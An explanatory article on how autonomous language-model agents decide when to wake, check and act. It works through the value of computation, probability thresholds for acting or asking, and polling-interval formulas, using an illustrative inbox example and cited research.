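# When an autonomous agent should spend computation checking whether to act

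## What does an agent decide when it decides whether to check?

An autonomous agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over time, observing its surroundings and choosing actions without a person directing each step. Many current agents choose their actions using a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and can also operate other software. Most start work when a person sends them a message. Others have a standing task, such as watching an inbox or a price, and must find out for themselves when it needs attention. A *check* is a computation that an agent runs to find out whether it should act. Every check uses computation, and most checks of a quiet inbox find nothing, but an agent that checks too seldom will act late or not at all.

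### The sleep-wake cycle

People often call agents with standing tasks "always-on", which is how they seem to the user. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for software developers, describes a program that is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while it sleeps. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token.) An event wakes the agent, which does its work, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. The period from waking to sleeping again is a *run*. A run's *trigger* is whatever starts it, which may be a clock time, an outside event or an earlier decision by the agent.

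Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, the documentation of a hosting service, gives a similar picture of agents that last for weeks or months. Their stored data and schedules survive hibernation, but working memory, including any timers there, may not. An agent can't notice anything while hibernating, so whatever will wake it has to be in place beforehand. Deciding to stop checking therefore includes deciding when to check again.

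An awake agent has four options: act now, check first, sleep until a set time, or sleep until some event occurs. *HALO* (2026), a test of assistants in a simulated environment, gives a language model a version of this choice at a series of checkpoints, where it can keep observing, inspect local information, or help. According to the instructions, the model may need to look before acting because an event may reveal a need without containing every fact that a good response requires. For example, a customer's message may show that she wants a refund, while the record that determines whether she is due one is in a database. The test sets the checkpoints, so the model does not choose how long to sleep.

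Other systems leave that choice to the agent. *Proactive AI* (2026) describes an open-source library, ProactiveAgent, in which the agent chooses how long to sleep, then wakes and decides whether to respond. A new message from the user wakes it early. The library thus combines *polling*, which means checking at scheduled times whether or not anything has changed, with *event-driven waking*, which means starting a run only when something outside the agent signals a change. For a language-model agent, a periodic wake-up to poll is called a *heartbeat*.

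Whether an agent is event-driven or polls depends on which part of the system one looks at. The agent in *Long-term Task-oriented Agent* (2026) stays dormant until outside conditions meet a requirement the user stated earlier. Its language model is event-driven, but the events come from a background monitor that polls the outside world and passes on only what matches. The monitor uses less computation than the model would if it did the polling itself.

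The same choice arises over seconds as well as days. Computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen as a person would, commonly wait a fixed time after each action before looking at the result. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) replaces the fixed wait with a small program that wakes the agent once the screen has stopped changing. A motionless page may still be loading, so the program has to judge whether more changes are coming.

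### Waking, thinking and acting as separate decisions

An agent that "decides whether to act" makes three decisions, each based on different information: whether to wake, how long to think once awake, and whether to act on what it has found. When it sets its next wake-up time, it has not yet seen what will arrive in the meantime, so it can rely only on what usually happens. Once awake, it can see the new material and must weigh the benefit of more reading or reasoning against the time they take. Whether it should then act depends on how likely it is that action is needed and how bad a mistake would be.

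*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) draws some of these distinctions for agents that help without being asked. It separates what prompts an agent to look for useful work (a user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review) from how far the agent goes with what it finds. The agent may do nothing, prepare material without showing it, suggest something for the user to approve, or carry the action out. An agent could therefore look for work often but rarely act, or look only when asked and then do a good deal that nobody requested. The paper also treats when to do the work as a separate choice. In its example, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a researcher's paper lacks some experiments. The researcher is busy and her processors are in use, so the agent runs the experiments overnight and presents a summary for review when they next interact.

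*Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computations to run and when to stop. Cox and Raja, in *Metareasoning*, call the choice between acting and continuing to reason the most basic decision in classical metareasoning. A planning program always has some best plan so far, and it should keep planning only while the expected improvement outweighs the loss from delay. Schut and Wooldridge (2002), in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, use MYCIN, an early program for advising on infectious diseases, to illustrate what happens without such a rule. MYCIN could not take time into account. If a specimen needed 48 hours for a positive identification, the program could not decide until then, whereas a physician must often treat on early signs of bacterial growth.

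Keeping the decisions apart matters most when an agent gets one wrong. A *false alarm* is waking or acting when it wasn't needed, and a *miss* is failing to do so when it was. A needless wake-up wastes one check, while a needless action may send an email that nobody can take back. An agent can therefore reasonably tolerate many false alarms when deciding whether to wake, but very few when deciding whether to act.

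### The costs on each side

The most visible resource a check uses is computation, which consumes the operator's tokens or energy. A check may also use resources that the agent's user needs. Oh and colleagues mention that unrequested work can take processor capacity and token allowances away from the user's own tasks.

Delay is harmful whether the agent spends it asleep or thinking. The *delay cost* is the loss per unit of time between an event that needs action and the agent noticing it, and further deliberation adds to the wait. The harm of a wrong act is a reason to keep deliberating, since more information usually makes a wrong act less likely. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) illustrates the conflict with a medical case. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing, and an automated assistant must recommend whether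 to put her on a mechanical ventilator. If she is in respiratory failure and treatment comes late, she faces a high risk of cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, a needless ventilator may be hard to remove, and she faces a long hospital stay with a high risk of dying of something like pneumonia. More computation would give a better estimate of which condition she has, but she may get worse while the computer works.

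The demand on people's attention is harder to measure. People still have to read an irrelevant suggestion, and poor work takes time to correct. Oh and colleagues argue that these burdens can outweigh the benefit of the help. In their scenario-based study with 30 participants, people often turned down assistance that competed with what they were doing, yet accepted it during their own inactive hours even when the output needed correction. Their trust fell sharply after the agent once took more or less initiative than they wanted, even if the outcome was correct, and did not always recover when the agent returned to the preferred behaviour. A small scenario-based study cannot show how large such effects would be over months of use, but it does suggest that counting correct actions leaves out part of the burden of an interruption.

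### An inbox with 200 items a day

One example is an assistant that watches someone's inbox, where most messages need no response.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Incoming items | 200 a day |
| Items that need action | 2 a day |
| One check | costs $0.10 |
| Acting on an item that needs it | gains $20 |
| Acting on an item that does not need it | loses $50 |
| Delay, for each item that needs action | costs $1 an hour |

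The figures are illustrative. Items arrive around the clock, and a check costs the same whether it covers one new item or everything since the last check. Leaving an item alone counts as zero, so a missed item means $20 forgone. The $50 covers all the harm of a wrong act, including the annoyance of whoever has to undo it.

The *expected value* of a choice is the average result it would bring over many repetitions. It equals the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses a gamble with an equal chance of losing €10 and winning €20, which gains €5 on average. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the average falls to zero. In the inbox, an item about which the assistant knows nothing has a 1 percent chance of needing action, since 2 in 200 do. Acting on it without checking has an expected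 value of 0.01 × $20 − 0.99 × $50, a loss of $49.30.

The assistant should act only when it is fairly sure that an item needs action. If *p* is the probability that it does, the expected gain from acting is $20 × *p* and the expected loss is $50 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 50/70, or about 71 percent. The assistant should act above this *probability threshold* and leave the item alone below it. Horvitz and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for the ventilator, and add that it shifts over time because late treatment of a patient in respiratory failure is worth less than prompt treatment. In the inbox, acting on an item that has waited five hours is worth $15 rather than $20, so the threshold rises to 50/65, or about 77 percent.

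A new item therefore starts at 1 percent, far below the threshold, and reading it may raise or lower the estimate. Whether the item is worth reading depends on the *value of computation*, which is how much the computation is expected to improve the choice, minus a penalty for the computation used.

To decide when to check an inbox, an agent can estimate the chance that something needing action has arrived. A standard way to do this is to model arrivals as a *Poisson process*, in which events occur independently at a constant average rate. If two items a day need action, the average gap between them is 12 hours, though the actual gaps vary widely. The chance that at least one arrives is about 8 percent in a given hour and about 63 percent in a given 12 hours. On roughly one day in seven, none arrive. The time since the last item doesn't affect these chances, so after ten hours without one,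 the chance for the next hour is still about 8 percent. The model is a simplification, because real mail bunches in working hours and one message prompts another.

With these numbers, checking very often and checking very rarely are both poor choices. An assistant that checks every minute spends $144 a day to find items worth $40 altogether. One that checks every 12 hours spends only $0.20 a day, but items that need action wait six hours on average, and the delay costs $12 a day.

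### Where the question came from

The economist Herbert Simon and the statistician I. J. Good were among the first to point out that choosing uses resources, which classical decision theory ignores. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simon wrote in 1947 that efficiency means getting the largest result from the resources at hand, and Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational behaviour take time and effort to apply. Good gave the name "type II rationality" to maximising expected value while accounting for the time and effort spent deliberating.

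In the late 1980s computer scientists began to build this idea into programs. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, discussed how to balance the benefit of more computation against the drawbacks of acting on a partial result. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a way for a program to estimate how individual computations would affect its choice. But in all such schemes, choosing the best computation is itself a computation, and often harder than the original problem, as Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*.

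This research mostly concerned a program already working on a problem. Engineers faced the question of when to look in the first place while designing operating systems, the software that manages a computer's own activity. In *My recollections of operating system design*, Edsger Dijkstra describes machines of the 1950s and 1960s whose processors had to check whether a slow device, such as a card reader, had finished its job. Programmers could insert instructions that probed the device. Frequent probing slowed the computation noticeably, infrequent probing made the machine slow to react, and a "no" could be out of date as soon as it came. The alternative was the interrupt, in which separate hardware detects the completion signal and makes the processor pause its current work. When two colleagues proposed it to Dijkstra in about early 1957, he panicked, by his own account, and put off the decision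 for three months. Interrupts came at unpredictable moments, so the machine would no longer behave the same way twice, and he did not see how he would find mistakes in his programs.

Control engineers faced a similar choice about when to measure. Åström and Bernhardsson (1999), in *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems*, compared controllers that measure at regular intervals with controllers that respond only when a quantity has moved by a set amount. Regular measurement had long been the usual method, largely because it simplifies the mathematics.

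The question matters again because agents now run for months. Anthropic reports a resurgence of such agents in 2026 and attributes it to language models that are better at judging what users want and when to consult them, and to falling prices. On one benchmark of long coding tasks, its Claude Opus 5.5 model cost 78 percent less per solved task than Opus 5. Anthropic sells these models, but prices are clearly falling. Dijkstra's probe tested a single condition, whereas a language model has to interpret what it finds and may misjudge it, and each check costs money. An assistant that checked the example inbox every hour for six months would run about 4,400 checks and cost about $440. Nearly all of those checks would be *self-initiated computation*, meaning computation that no person asked for at the time it ran.

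## When is a computation worth its cost?

Most of an inbox assistant's checks find nothing. Such a check may still have been worth running, because the agent had to decide whether to run it before knowing the result. Its value depends on how much it could be expected to improve the agent's choice of action. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave this idea its standard form in "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991), and later researchers have either applied their formula or tried to correct its simplifications.

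### The value of one more computation

An agent that must act at once takes the action with the highest expected value, given what it believes. If it computes first, its beliefs may change, and it then takes whichever action looks best. Russell and Wefald define the value of the computation as the expected value of the best action after computing, minus the value of the action the agent now prefers, minus the cost of computing. In symbols, close to those of De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*:

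VOC(*k*, *b*) = E[ max E[U(*a′*) | *b′*] − max E[U(*a*) | *b*] ] − cost(*k*)

Here *k* is the computation, *b* is what the agent believes now, *b′* is what it will believe afterwards, and U is the utility of an action. The outer E averages over the computation's possible results, and each "max" picks the best action under the relevant beliefs. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and should stop thinking and act once no computation has a positive value.

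The expected value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, can't be negative, because the agent can keep its present choice and switches only when the result makes another action look better. If no possible result would make it switch, the computation has no value, however much the agent would learn.

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example in which an agent must choose one of three options. Option A is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, option B is worth 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and option C has a fixed, known value. The agent can learn the exact value of A or B at a cost of 0.2 each. Suppose C is worth 0. The agent prefers B, which averages 1. Checking B would not by itself change that choice, since even 0.25 beats the averages of A and C. Checking A would lead the agent to switch half the time and gain 0.5 when it does, so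 the check is worth 0.25 before the cost. If C is worth 1 instead, checking B is worth more than checking A, because the agent can fall back on C if B turns out badly. B itself is the same in both cases, so the value of a check depends on the agent's alternatives as well as on the option being checked.

An early test used the board game Othello. Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, wrote a program that kept examining future positions while the expected benefit outweighed the time required. It skipped any position whose value could not change which move looked best. Russell played it against alpha-beta search, the standard method, which looked six moves ahead and used the same formula to evaluate positions. The selective program won six of eight games and examined about 76,000 positions, compared with 4.6 million for alpha-beta. Eight games are too few to establish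 which program played better, but the sixtyfold difference in positions examined is unlikely to be due to chance.

Liu's (1999) *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, a student's notes on Russell and Wefald's book, describes their simplifying assumption that the cost of time depends only on how long the computation lasts. In the inbox, an hour's delay costs $1 if the item needs action and nothing if it doesn't. An agent that assigned every item the same hourly cost would therefore spend too little time checking items that can wait and too much checking urgent ones.

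### The range in which a check pays

In the inbox example, let *B* be the $20 gained by acting on an item that needs action, and *H* the $50 lost by acting on one that does not. As before, *p* is the chance that an item needs action. Suppose a check costs *c* and is always right.

After such a check the agent acts only when it should, so its expected gain is *pB*. How much the check adds depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. If *p* is below the 71 percent threshold for acting, the agent would have left the item alone, and the check adds *pB*. If *p* is above the threshold, the agent would have acted, and the check avoids the expected harm, (1 − *p*)*H*. Before subtracting its cost, *c*, the check is therefore worth the smaller of *pB* and (1 − *p*)*H*. Checking is worthwhile when both amounts exceed *c*, that is, when *p* lies between *c*/*B* and 1 − *c*/*H*.

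| | Check costs $0.10 | Check costs $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest *p* at which a check pays | 0.5% | 20% |
| Highest *p* at which a check pays | 99.8% | 92% |
| Net value of a check at *p* = 1% | $0.10 | −$3.80 |
| Net value of a check at *p* = 71% | $14.19 | $10.29 |

The agent should leave the item alone below the lower limit and act above the upper limit, without checking in either case. A new item starts at 1 percent, which justifies a ten-cent check but not a four-dollar one. Delay reduces the gain from acting, which raises the lower limit. A check is most valuable at the 71 percent threshold, where acting and leaving the item alone have equal expected value. A perfect check is worth $14.29 there, so an agent should never run a check that costs more.

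For an agent that has been asleep, *p* depends on the time since it last looked, because unseen arrivals accumulate. The time since the last arrival is irrelevant in the Poisson model. The chance that at least one item needing action is waiting after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*/12), or 22 percent after three hours and 57 percent after ten. Since one check covers everything unread, the agent can treat the whole batch as a single item with this *p*. A ten-cent check becomes worth its cost after 3.6 minutes, and a four-dollar check after about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The upper limit does not apply to unread mail, because the agent cannot answer a message it has not seen.

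Checking as soon as *p* passes the lower limit would be a mistake. At ten cents a check, an assistant that did so would run about 400 checks a day and spend $40, the full value of the day's two items. The formula compares checking now with never checking, but a sleeping agent can also check later, when one check will cover more mail.

### Acting, asking or staying silent

Asking the user is sometimes the easiest way to find out whether to act. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research system that scanned the email a person opened and offered to arrange any meetings it mentioned. A text classifier, initially trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling, estimated the probability that the user wanted the calendar. LookOut could then fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

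Horvitz assigns a utility to every combination of what the system does and what the user really wants. The expected utility of each option, plotted against the probability that the user wants help, is a straight line, and the system takes the option whose line is highest at the estimated probability. With only two options, acting and doing nothing, the lines cross once, at a threshold like the inbox's 71 percent. Asking adds a flatter line, because a needless question does less harm than a needless action, but a user who wants help would prefer that the system act without asking. Asking is therefore usually best at intermediate probabilities, which gives the system two thresholds, between doing nothing and asking and between asking and acting.

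A question is a check that a person carries out. If the user always answers correctly and each question costs $4 of attention, the inbox assistant should stay silent below 20 percent, ask between 20 and 92 percent, and act above that, as with the four-dollar check. Horvitz's version is more general because the cost of a question can depend on whether the user wanted help. If a question costs $1 when it is welcome and $6 when it interrupts a user who didn't want help, the lower threshold rises to 24 percent and the upper one to 98 percent, so the assistant should ask a little less readily but almost never act without asking.

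The threshold for acting also rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry and loses more from inaction. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds by hand. Horvitz measured how long people read a message before opening the calendar themselves. This time increased with message length, up to a point, and LookOut waited accordingly before offering help.

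All of this depends on the classifier's probabilities being roughly accurate. If it assigns a 95 percent probability to messages where users want help only 60 percent of the time, the system will act when it should ask, and adjusting the utilities won't reveal the error. Horvitz describes the design and the timing study but doesn't measure whether the thresholds left people better off.

### When one computation leads to another

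The full value of a computation depends on what the agent might compute afterwards, which is usually too much to work out. Russell and Wefald, in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989), avoided the problem by valuing each computation as if it were the last before acting. They call this the single-step assumption and show that it is "untenable in general", although an Othello program built on it soundly beat alpha-beta search.

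Two or three computations can change a choice when one cannot, and the single-step assumption leaves this out. Suppose the inbox assistant reads items one at a time, at $0.10 a reading, and each reading gives the right answer 95 percent of the time. If the first reading of a new item says "yes", the chance that the item needs action rises from 1 percent to only 16 percent, far short of the 71 percent needed to act. No result of a single reading can lead the assistant to act, so under the assumption a reading has a net value of -$0.10 and the assistant never opens anything.

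The assistant could instead plan several readings ahead. A second "yes" would raise the chance to 78 percent, and a third to 99 percent. If the assistant reads each item up to three times, stops at the first "no", and acts only after three "yes" answers, it gains 16.5 cents per item on average. The readings cost only 10.7 cents per item, because 94 percent of items drop out after the first. Over 200 items, the assistant is about $12 a day better off than under the one-step rule. This assumes that errors in different readings are independent. A language model that has misread a message once is likely to misread it the same way again, so real rereadings are worth less.

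Hay and colleagues handle such sequences by treating the choice of computations as a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions made in stages. The model lists the possible states, the actions available in each, the reward for each step, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another, which depends only on the current state and the action. Here a state is the set of results the agent has computed so far, whereas in most applications it describes the outside world. In each state the agent can run another computation, which subtracts *c* from the reward and leads to a new state, or stop and receive the expected value of the action that then looks best. A *policy* is a rule for choosing one of these options in every state. Its value is the expected quality of the final choice minus *c* times the expected number of computations.

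Researchers still use this model. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), a formal account of reasoning in language models, applies it to planning. In planning, the value of expanding one branch of a decision tree depends on whether the agent will later expand others.

Hay and colleagues prove that, within the model, the one-step policy can stop computing too early but never too late. Whenever it computes, the best policy does too, because the best policy also has the option of running one computation and then stopping. This result depends on the facts staying the same while the agent thinks, so it does not cover the sleeping assistant, whose next check becomes more valuable as mail accumulates. The one-step rule would wake that assistant too soon.

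### How much checking the best policy does

The sequential model also gives a limit on how much an agent should compute. Let *N* be the number of computations the best policy runs, which depends on their results. Hay and colleagues use a short argument to bound the average of *N*.

An agent can always act at once, without computing at all. The best policy must do at least as well as that, so the improvement it expects in its final choice has to cover what it expects to spend:

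*c* × E[*N*] ≤ expected value of the final choice − value of acting now

No amount of computing can improve the choice by more than *perfect information* would, meaning knowledge of exactly how each action would turn out. The *value of perfect information* is the expected gain from having that knowledge before choosing. It is at least as large as the right-hand side above, and dividing by *c* gives

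E[*N*] ≤ value of perfect information / *c*

For a new inbox item, the agent would gain 1 percent of $20, or $0.20, from perfect information. The best policy therefore averages at most two checks per item at ten cents each, and at most 0.05 at $4 each. An average below one means it runs no checks, because the policy runs a first check either on every such item or on none. For an item at the 71 percent threshold, the upper bound is an average of 143 ten-cent checks. The bound is often loose, but an operator can compute it from an estimate of the stakes and the price of a check, without knowing the best policy. An agent that averages more checks than the bound spends more on them than perfect information would be worth.

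The bound applies to the average because it comes from comparing expected gain with expected cost. Individual cases can run much longer. With the 95 percent reader, a "yes" followed by a "no" brings the estimate back to exactly 1 percent. If reading was worthwhile at 1 percent the first time, it is worthwhile again, since the money already spent is gone either way. About 5 percent of items return to their starting estimate this way after two readings, and some of those will do so again. Hay and colleagues give a similar example, in which simulated successes and failures of an uncertain option cancel out. The chance of a run lasting a given length falls exponentially as the length grows but never reaches zero, so although the best policy eventually stops with probability one, no fixed number of computations is enough for every case.

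Some problems do have a maximum number of simulations worth running. In one that Hay and colleagues analyse, the agent chooses between an option with a known value and one that succeeds at an unknown rate. Every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. Each simulation of the uncertain option moves the estimated rate less than the one before, because the agent is averaging over a longer record, so eventually no further simulation can be worth its cost. When success is worth 1 and each simulation costs c, the best policy runs at most 1/(4*c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 if c is 0.01. An agent whose evidence can keep cancelling out has no such maximum, so its operator must set one if a single long run would do damage.

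### Learning which computations to run

Finding the best policy exactly is feasible only for small problems, so researchers have looked for approximations that account for more than one step. Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy, which allows for any number of future computations but only about one action at a time. In tests with 25 options, it did better than the one-step policy and the other rules they tried.

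They also tested a simpler estimate of the value of computation in the board game Go, on a small 9-by-9 board. Their program stopped simulating games once another simulation seemed unlikely to change its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. Given 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64 percent of its games against a version of the same program that used a standard search method. The advantage was largest with an intermediate number of simulations per move. Stopping early led to bad moves when the program had very few simulations, and saving simulations helped little when it had very many.

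In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) had a program learn its policy for choosing computations from experience. Their method starts from two quantities that are easier to calculate than the true value of computation, the benefit of a single computation and the benefit of perfect information. If more computing never makes the expected choice worse, the benefit of computing as well as possible lies between these two. The method estimates the value of a computation as a weighted mix of both benefits and a third, the benefit of perfect information about only the facts relevant to that computation, minus a weighted cost. The program practises on many simulated problems and adjusts the weights until its results stop improving. It needs little practice because there are only a few weights.

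The method was tested on three kinds of artificial problem. In one, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned policy came within 5.2 percent of the best possible score at every penalty level. It beat the one-step policy by 20 percent on average at penalty levels where gathering more than one piece was worthwhile.

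In a harder problem, the program divided its computation among two to five options with unknown success rates. The learned policy scored 0.654, compared with 0.660 for the best policy, 0.60 for the one-step policy and 0.20 for a policy that always deliberated as long as it could. The blinkered policy scored 0.656, so learning brought no improvement over it. Learning helped more in planning tasks, where the program could uncover rewards along a branching set of paths in exchange for a deduction from its own reward. The learned policy earned 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for an adapted blinkered policy and 0.307 for the one-step policy. The policy that always deliberated lost 1.74 per step, because it took deductions for far more information than it could use.

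These scores leave out the time the program spends choosing computations, which is the start of a regress. Callaway and colleagues include it in a simulated emergency. An official has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado, and can run weather simulations that take between 15 minutes and 16 hours each. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits. The learned policy took a few thousandths of a second to choose the next simulation. Even when the researchers assumed each choice took about 3.6 seconds, choosing took up at most the time of one simulation, and the policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly.

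The saving depends on checks taking much more computation than choosing them does, as is true of a tornado simulation or a long run of a language model. The method would be harder to apply to an agent reading someone's mail, which has many unknowns and no exact model of what each computation might reveal. Callaway and colleagues assume that the program has such a model, and the time needed to calculate the value of perfect information grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

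### Training language models to reason selectively

A language model can learn when to reason even if it has no explicit model of its own computations. De Sabbata and colleagues tried this in 2024 with a reward based on the value of computation. Their models wrote out intermediate reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before answering each question. The reward for each chain was the amount it raised the log probability the model assigned to the correct answer, minus 0.1 for each token. The model wrote four chains per question, and the researchers trained it further on those that scored above the average for that question. They repeated the process five times, on questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

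The experiments used two Llama models from Meta, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both are far weaker than the models that run agents in 2026. The main comparison was with STaR, which trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, regardless of length. The models trained with the new reward wrote 23 to 32 percent fewer tokens than those trained with STaR. Their average accuracy was slightly higher, at 50.1 percent versus 47.4 percent for the smaller model and 63.5 percent versus 61.9 percent for the larger, but the margins of error overlap.

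Shorter reasoning could mean that a model has learned to think when it helps, or that it thinks less about everything. To tell these apart, De Sabbata and colleagues separated the questions a model could answer without reasoning (easy) from those it could not (hard). Under their method, the smaller model's chains were 50 percent shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34 percent under STaR. For the larger model the figure was 36 percent under both methods, so theirs shortened its reasoning without making it more selective. Instruction-tuned versions of the same models wrote almost equally long chains for easy and hard questions.

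The reward also differs from Russell and Wefald's formula in how it values reasoning that only makes the agent surer of an answer it would have given anyway. The formula gives such reasoning no value, but this training rewarded it because it raised the probability of the correct answer. A model trained this way might learn to keep confirming what it already believes, though the length penalty limits this.

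Other researchers used different methods to shorten reasoning in 2025. De Sabbata and colleagues describe work by Arora and Zanette, who added a length penalty to the reward for correct answers in mathematics. They also describe CoT-Valve and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which let someone outside the model control how long it reasons. External control makes the amount of computation predictable, but whoever sets the limit has to guess how hard a question will be.

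None of these methods determines when an agent should wake, because they all start with the model already given a question. De Sabbata and colleagues say that they have not tested their reward on agents, and that it would have to include a penalty for tool use. For the inbox assistant, it would also need a penalty for delay and a record of the mail that went unanswered while the assistant was inactive.

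## How often should an agent check when nothing announces a change?

An agent that polls can choose its next wake-up time well if it knows how often events need action, how much computation a check uses and how much harm a delay causes. When all of these are constant, the agent should check at regular intervals, and a short formula gives the best interval.

### The square-root interval

Suppose that events needing action arrive at an average rate λ, that each one costs *d* per hour until the agent notices it, and that a check costs *c*. An agent that wakes every *T* hours spends *c*/*T* an hour on checks. An event is equally likely to arrive at any point between two checks, so it waits *T*/2 on average, and delay costs λ*dT*/2 an hour. The total is

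cost per hour = *c*/*T* + λ*dT*/2

A longer interval reduces the spending on checks and increases the cost of delay. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + λ*d*/2, equals zero, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/λ*d*)

At this interval the agent loses as much to delay as it spends on checks. In the inbox example, λ is one item every 12 hours, *d* is $1 and *c* is $0.10, so *T* is √2.4 hours, or about 93 minutes.

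| Interval | Checks a day | Spending on checks | Cost of delay | Total a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,440 | $144.00 | $0.02 | $144.02 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | $4.80 | $0.50 | $5.30 |
| 93 minutes | 15.5 | $1.55 | $1.55 | $3.10 |
| 3 hours | 8 | $0.80 | $3.00 | $3.80 |
| 12 hours | 2 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $12.20 |

The 198 daily items that need no action don't appear in the formula. They matter only if reading them makes each check more expensive.

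The total changes slowly near its minimum. An interval *k* times too long or too short multiplies the total by (*k* + 1/*k*)/2, so an interval that is off by a factor of two adds 25 percent. Because the best interval depends on the square root of the rate of events, the operator would have to misjudge that rate by a factor of four to make that error. A rough guess at the rate is therefore usually good enough.

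The formula assumes that every hour of delay is equally harmful. If an invitation expires after an hour and missing it would be serious, the agent has to check more than once an hour, even if the formula gives a longer interval based on the average harm from delay.

### When checks get cheaper

The price of a check is falling quickly. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell on average by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Individual cases vary widely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes one in which the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

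If a check in the inbox example becomes 13 times cheaper, the best interval shrinks by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. The assistant should then check every 26 minutes instead of every 93, or 56 times a day instead of 15 or 16. Its daily spending on checks falls only by a factor of 3.6, from $1.55 to $0.43, because it checks more often. The daily cost of delay falls by the same amount. An operator who kept the old interval would spend only $0.12 a day on checks but would still lose $1.55 to delay, for a total of $1.67 instead of $0.86.

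After a second such year, the best interval would be about seven minutes, or some 200 checks a day. The agent thus does more computation on its own initiative but spends less on it in total. But some costs of checking don't fall with the price of a language model. Cho (2001) points out in *Crawling the Web* that a program that downloads web pages also uses the resources of the sites it visits. If one cent of the ten-cent check were a fixed fee for such use and the other nine cents fell thirteenfold, the best interval would shorten by a factor of 2.4 instead of 3.6.

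### Rates that change with time

A fixed interval is no longer best when events are more likely at some times than at others. Suppose two items a day still need action, but 90 percent of them arrive during an eight-hour working day. The assistant can apply the formula to each period separately, checking every 57 minutes by day and every four hours at night. This lowers the total cost from $3.10 to $2.50 a day. Dropping the night checks would raise it to about $3.40, because the few items that arrive at night would wait eight hours on average. But if nobody can act on an item before morning, overnight delay costs nothing and the night checks are wasted.

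Maintenance engineers face a related problem with machines that become more likely to fail as they age, where only an inspection reveals the failure. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best inspection times in 1963. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, restate their model, in which a single failure happens at an unknown time, inspections are instantaneous and always right, and the process ends when an inspection finds the failure. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that the failure has happened by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the corresponding density, meaning the probability per unit of time that it happens at *t*. The best inspection times *t*₁, *t*₂, *t*₃ and so on satisfy

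*t*ₖ₊₁ − *t*ₖ = [*F*(*t*ₖ) − *F*(*t*ₖ₋₁)] / *f*(*t*ₖ) − *c*/*d*

The condition comes from considering what happens if the engineer postpones one inspection by a moment. Any failure since the previous inspection then goes unnoticed for a moment longer. But if a failure happens during that moment, the engineer finds it at this inspection instead of the next, which saves one inspection and the wait until it. At the best inspection times, the expected loss equals the expected saving.

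When the failure rate is constant, all the gaps between checks are equal. With the inbox's numbers, the condition gives a gap of 91 minutes. The simpler formula, which is a good approximation when events are rare compared with checks, gives 93. When the failure rate rises over time, the gaps shrink. Kaio and Osaki give the example of a machine with an average life of 200 time units, where an inspection costs 20 and each time unit of undetected failure costs 1. The first inspection comes at time 123, and the next four gaps are 77, 70, 67 and 65.

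Each gap depends on the one before, so the engineer has to find the first inspection time by trial and error. A first guess is the time by which the expected cost of undetected failure equals the cost of one inspection. If a gap comes out longer than the one before it, the first inspection should be earlier; if a gap comes out negative, it should be later. The method also requires that the ratio *f*(*t* + Δ)/*f*(*t*) fall steadily as *t* increases, for any Δ > 0. Later inspection times are very sensitive to the first. In Kaio and Osaki's example, a first inspection at 122.889 puts the fourteenth at 898, while a first inspection at 122.941 puts it at 963. Yet the expected costs of the two schedules differ by only 0.1 percent.

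Since the exact times matter so little, approximations work well. Keller, in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974), assumed that inspections are frequent enough to be described by a density, the number per unit of time. The best density is √(*r*(*t*)*d*/2*c*), where *r*(*t*) is the current failure rate of a machine that has not yet failed. The gap between inspections is then the square-root interval with the current rate in place of the average. Kaio and Osaki derived a schedule from a refined version of this idea, and it costs 0.5 percent more than the best one. Keller also found the schedule with the lowest worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

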